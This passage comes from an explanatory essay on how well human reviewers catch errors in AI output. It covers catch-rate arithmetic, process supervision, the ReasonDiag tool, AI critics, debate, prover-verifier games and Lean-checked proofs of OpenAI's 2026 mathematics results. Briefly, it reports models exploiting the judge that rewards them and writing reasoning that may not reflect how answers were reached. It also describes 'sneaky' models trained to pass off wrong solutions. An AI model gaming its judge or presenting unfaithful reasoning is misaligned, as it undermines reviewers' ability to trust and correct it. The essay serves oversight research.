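Here h is the share of results that are harmful, c is the share of harmful results that reviewers catch, and f is the share of good results that they wrongly flag. In this example, the chance that an approved result is harmful is 30 in 9,435, or about 1 in 315. Without review it would be 1 in 100, so review cuts it to about a third.

The 565 flags also create a lot of work. Only 70 are correct, so about seven in eight are false alarms. Spending half an hour on each flag would take more than 280 hours. A person who finds that most flags are mistaken may start to dismiss them quickly, and dismissing a fifth of the correct ones would let 14 more harmful results through.

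The 70% catch rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so it doesn't show whether a particular approved result is safe. For instance, 60 of the 100 harmful results might contain a visible mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other 40 might omit something important, which reviewers catch 40% of the time. Reviewers would then catch 54 of the first kind and 16 of the second, for the same total of 70, but 24 of the 30 harmful results they approved would contain omissions. If the harm depends on a fact that no reviewer knows, as it did for the programmers who saw the asthma rule, the chance of catching it could be zero.

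Reviewers can't tell from their own confidence whether the reasoning is sound or they have missed an error. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people who had missed an error trusted the reasoning about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

The average can also stop being accurate. If a new system produced harmful results 10% of the time, equally good reviewers would approve 8,850 results, of which 300, or about 1 in 30, would be harmful. Training a system on reviewers' approval could also lower the catch rate, so a rate measured on last year's system may be too high for this year's. This matters most for a single decision with very large consequences, where a good record over thousands of smaller decisions provides little reassurance.

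### How to measure what experts catch

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that used members of the public, simple models or short time limits. None of these experiments had specialists check the written reasoning of the most capable current models on tasks from the specialists' own work. Researchers could settle much of the question by measuring how many errors experts catch in real tasks where the errors are known.

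The researchers would need results from work the experts do anyway, such as treatment plans for doctors and code changes for engineers. Some errors could be planted, but others should be real AI mistakes that somebody discovered later, because planted errors may be easier to spot. The researchers would randomly assign experts to see either the result alone or the result with its reasoning. They would count false alarms as well as catches, since an expert who flags everything catches every error.

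If the weak form is true, experts who see the reasoning will catch more errors without raising many more false alarms. The researchers should report each kind of error separately, because reasoning could help people find contradictions but not omissions. They should also include shared mistakes, where the wrong answer is the one most experts would have expected.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, each group would need about 350 reviews of faulty results, and more if the same experts did many of them. If 1% of the results were faulty, as might be the case in practice, each group would need about 35,000 reviews in total. The researchers could reduce that to about 3,500 by making 10% of the results faulty, but experts who see errors that often may look harder for them than they normally would.

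*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test in which doctors chose insulin doses with help from an AI system. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons in the explanation so that they no longer made medical sense, and didn't tell the doctors. Companies could similarly slip known errors into the review queue during ordinary work and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. Airport security services already do this with false images of weapons in luggage scans. This would measure what share of the errors reviewers catch under their real workload, and repeating it after each new model would show whether that share had fallen.

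## Whether AI critics, stepwise checking and formal proof help reviewers

Reviewers who miss errors in readable reasoning might catch more with a machine's help. Developers have trained models on people's judgments of individual reasoning steps, given reviewers a second model that criticises the first one's output, and translated arguments into a language that a computer can check. Most of this work concerns mathematics and code, where people can usually agree on what counts as an error.

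### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a nonsensical method. Training based only on final answers rewards this. Process supervision, which Ought proposed for much broader tasks, means evaluating the steps instead.

In the usual version, people mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong, and a second model learns to predict their marks. It can then score a new solution:

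score = P(step 1 is right) × P(step 2 is right) × …

If a solution has five steps that are each 95% likely to be right, multiplying the probabilities gives it a score of about 0.77. If one of the steps is only 20% likely to be right, the score falls to about 0.16, whatever the final answer is. Developers use these scores to choose among several solutions or as a reward in training.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on each reasoning step, using school mathematics problems. Training on final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less labelling. But to get sound reasoning, they needed either marks on the steps or a second model that imitated such marks. Their best system's reasoning was faulty in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer,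 compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained one scoring model on about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems, and another on final answers. Each model then chose one of many generated solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps chose a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, and the model trained on final answers did so for 72%.

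Rewarding individual reasoning steps did not become the dominant method. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step rewards for its R1 model and abandoned them. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and it warned that models learn to exploit the model that judges them. Later that year, the company returned to judging the reasoning itself for DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs. A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so one model looked for gaps in the proofs and a further check tested whether those gaps were real.

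Step rewards also encourage a model to write steps that the judge rates highly, whether or not they match the computation behind the answer. So this training can make the written reasoning sounder while making it harder to tell whether it truly describes how the model reached its answer.

### A tool that flags suspicious steps

Reviewers can also check steps after a model has written them. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that does this for a chain of thought. It splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. To check an inference, it uses a language model to translate the premises and conclusion into formulas, and another program tests whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspicious sentences in red and links them to the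 later steps they affect.

An unstated assumption makes the test fail, so the tool should be able to catch some omissions, which are the errors people notice least. But the test is reliable only if the translation into formulas is accurate.

Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 chains of thought containing 1,171 checkable sentences that people had already labelled. On average, it caught 80% of the wrong sentences in a chain, but only 31% of its flags were correct. When asked to judge each sentence, OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 caught 4% with a different prompt, adapted from one for judging longer passages, so a critic's catch rate can depend heavily on its instructions.

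At these rates, a ReasonDiag user checking a hundred-sentence chain with ten wrong sentences would get about eight correct flags and 18 false alarms. Checking those flags may still be quicker than searching all hundred sentences unaided. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the tool wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it, so a reviewer could sometimes clear several false alarms by checking one step.

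Sixteen people then used the tool on two problems. A mathematics student traced a wrong answer in a 97-step chain to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. Another participant noticed that the model first marked a baseball statistic as uncertain and later repeated it as fact. The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. However, the study had no comparison group without the tool, and ratings don't show how many errors people caught. Subtle logical errors still took the participants time and sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

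The tool checks whether the written steps are sound, but not whether the AI used them to reach its answer. Its users may also not have all the steps. Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text.

### Critics, debaters and easier proofs

An AI critic writes its objections in ordinary language. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one to review code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had just found it. The critic learned from these examples and from people's ratings of its reviews.

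On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the AI critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers. But it reported some bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject or damage working code. Teams of one person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This is good evidence that a critic can help reviewers, though mostly in checking whether code works as intended.

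A single critic can mislead a reviewer who has no way to check it. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

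*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a later experiment in which people judged factual claims about covid-19 and climate change. They were more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after consulting one, and the debates helped even some people who began with mistaken beliefs. This is encouraging because a reviewer who shares the AI's mistake is especially likely to miss it. But both experiments used questions that already had answers. If the question is what a new hospital policy will do, neither debater can quote a passage that settles it.

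Developers can also train the first model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded a larger model for right solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier trained on increasingly convincing wrong solutions.

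As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get right answers. A developer might accept lower accuracy when people must check the results. However, the method needs known correct answers, and nobody has those for the effects of a policy that no hospital has tried.

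### What Lean guarantees

Formal proof gives the firmest evidence that reasoning is sound. In Lean, a language and program for checking proofs, the author writes a statement and its proof in a precise form. A small core program then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. If this program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whether or not an AI system wrote it.

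Lean can't confirm that the statement is the one somebody meant to prove. For example, a famous conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. With whole numbers starting at 0, a correct version is:

for every n there is a p such that p > n, and both p and p + 2 are prime

An AI system, or a tired mathematician, might instead write:

for every n there is a p such that, if p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime

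The second statement is trivial to prove by choosing p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the condition after "if" is never met, so the whole statement counts as true in logic. Lean would accept this proof, which is valid but has nothing to do with twin primes.

A person can catch the mistake by reading the statement, which is much shorter than most research proofs. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader must also check the underlying definitions, since a faulty one can change the meaning of a statement that looks correct.

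### A checked proof that differs from the paper

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether equations for fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, then compared the paper with the Lean code and argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two proofs do not correspond. The result may well still be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But if the proofs differ, anyone who studies the paper because they believe Lean verified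 it is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

Hansen also proves that no computer program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem he shows to be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limits only methods that must work for every text. Just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, mathematicians can often agree on what a particular theorem means. They will find this harder when an AI system wrote the paper, because they will have no human author to ask.

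In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics and the subject of another prize problem. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the Lean proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description does not accept as a solution unless further properties are also proved. A follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the physicists who assessed the work mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the written claims. Both posts come from one hostile critic, but if the critic is right, reviewers can confirm that the code matches the claims even when the claims fall short of solving the problem.

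### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of mathematics, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave a model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

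OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. The error had passed every check before publication. A complete Lean proof could not have contained that step, because Lean's core program would have rejected it.

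Outside checking will take time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American soon after the release that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. These informed first impressions don't give an error rate for the collection.

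A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) used ChatGPT as a critic. It called one of the most prominent results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. That verdict gives experts a reason to check the paper, but they are still needed because a reader who can't follow the paper has little way to tell whether the verdict is right.

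The share of approved proofs that are wrong also depends on how many failed attempts the critic reviews. A model might attempt 4,000 problems, solve 400, and write a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. A critic that approves 95% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones would pass 380 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones, so almost one in six approved proofs would be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate this risk. Lean would remove all 72 wrong proofs if somebody had stated every theorem correctly, but it would also hold back correct proofs that nobody had managed to formalise.

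### From a sound result to a beneficial one

Even in mathematics, a correct result may do little good. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed that the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. They had hoped a solution would bring new tools for understanding fluids, and eventually better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. The proof might still turn out to be beneficial, but verifying it in Lean can't show whether it will.

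The aids differ in how much they check besides whether the reasoning is sound. ReasonDiag's web search can correct a false belief before a plan relies on it. An AI critic that has learned from medical texts could warn a hospital that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, even though the hospital's own records suggest the opposite. A debater could bring up what would happen to asthmatics treated at home. All of these can improve a reviewer's forecast, but they do so by adding knowledge of hospitals and patients, which a sound chain of inferences may not contain. The reviewer also needs some reason to trust that knowledge, since critics invent problems as well as finding real ones.

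Formal proof can cover consequences only if somebody has described them mathematically, as in guaranteed safe AI. A mistake in that description, like the one about twin primes, could give a hospital a valid proof that a dangerous discharge policy is safe. None of these aids can settle whether the consequences are good, although a critic or debater might point out a group whose interests the reviewer had forgotten.

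### Testing the aids on known effects

Researchers could test which harms AI critics, stepwise checking and formal proof help reviewers catch by giving these aids to reviewers of past decisions whose effects are now known. Software is a convenient place to start because companies keep the original changes and records of what went wrong. The researchers might collect 400 changes to hospital software: 200 that did no harm, 100 with coding mistakes that caused harm, and 100 that worked exactly as written but still caused harm, for example because nurses relied on a warning that the change moved to another screen.

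They would then randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with a step checker, with an AI critic, with two debaters, or with a formal proof that the code met its written requirements. Each reviewer would say whether the code was sound and, separately, whether the hospital should use it. The changes would have to be more recent than the AI systems' training data, so that no system could recall what had happened. Only adopted changes have known effects, so the trial would measure what the aids add to the ordinary review those changes had already passed.

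If the aids test only soundness, reviewers who use them will catch more coding mistakes but no more of the changes that worked as written and still did harm. If an aid also helps reviewers judge consequences, they will catch more of those harmful changes too, without rejecting many more of the 200 harmless ones.
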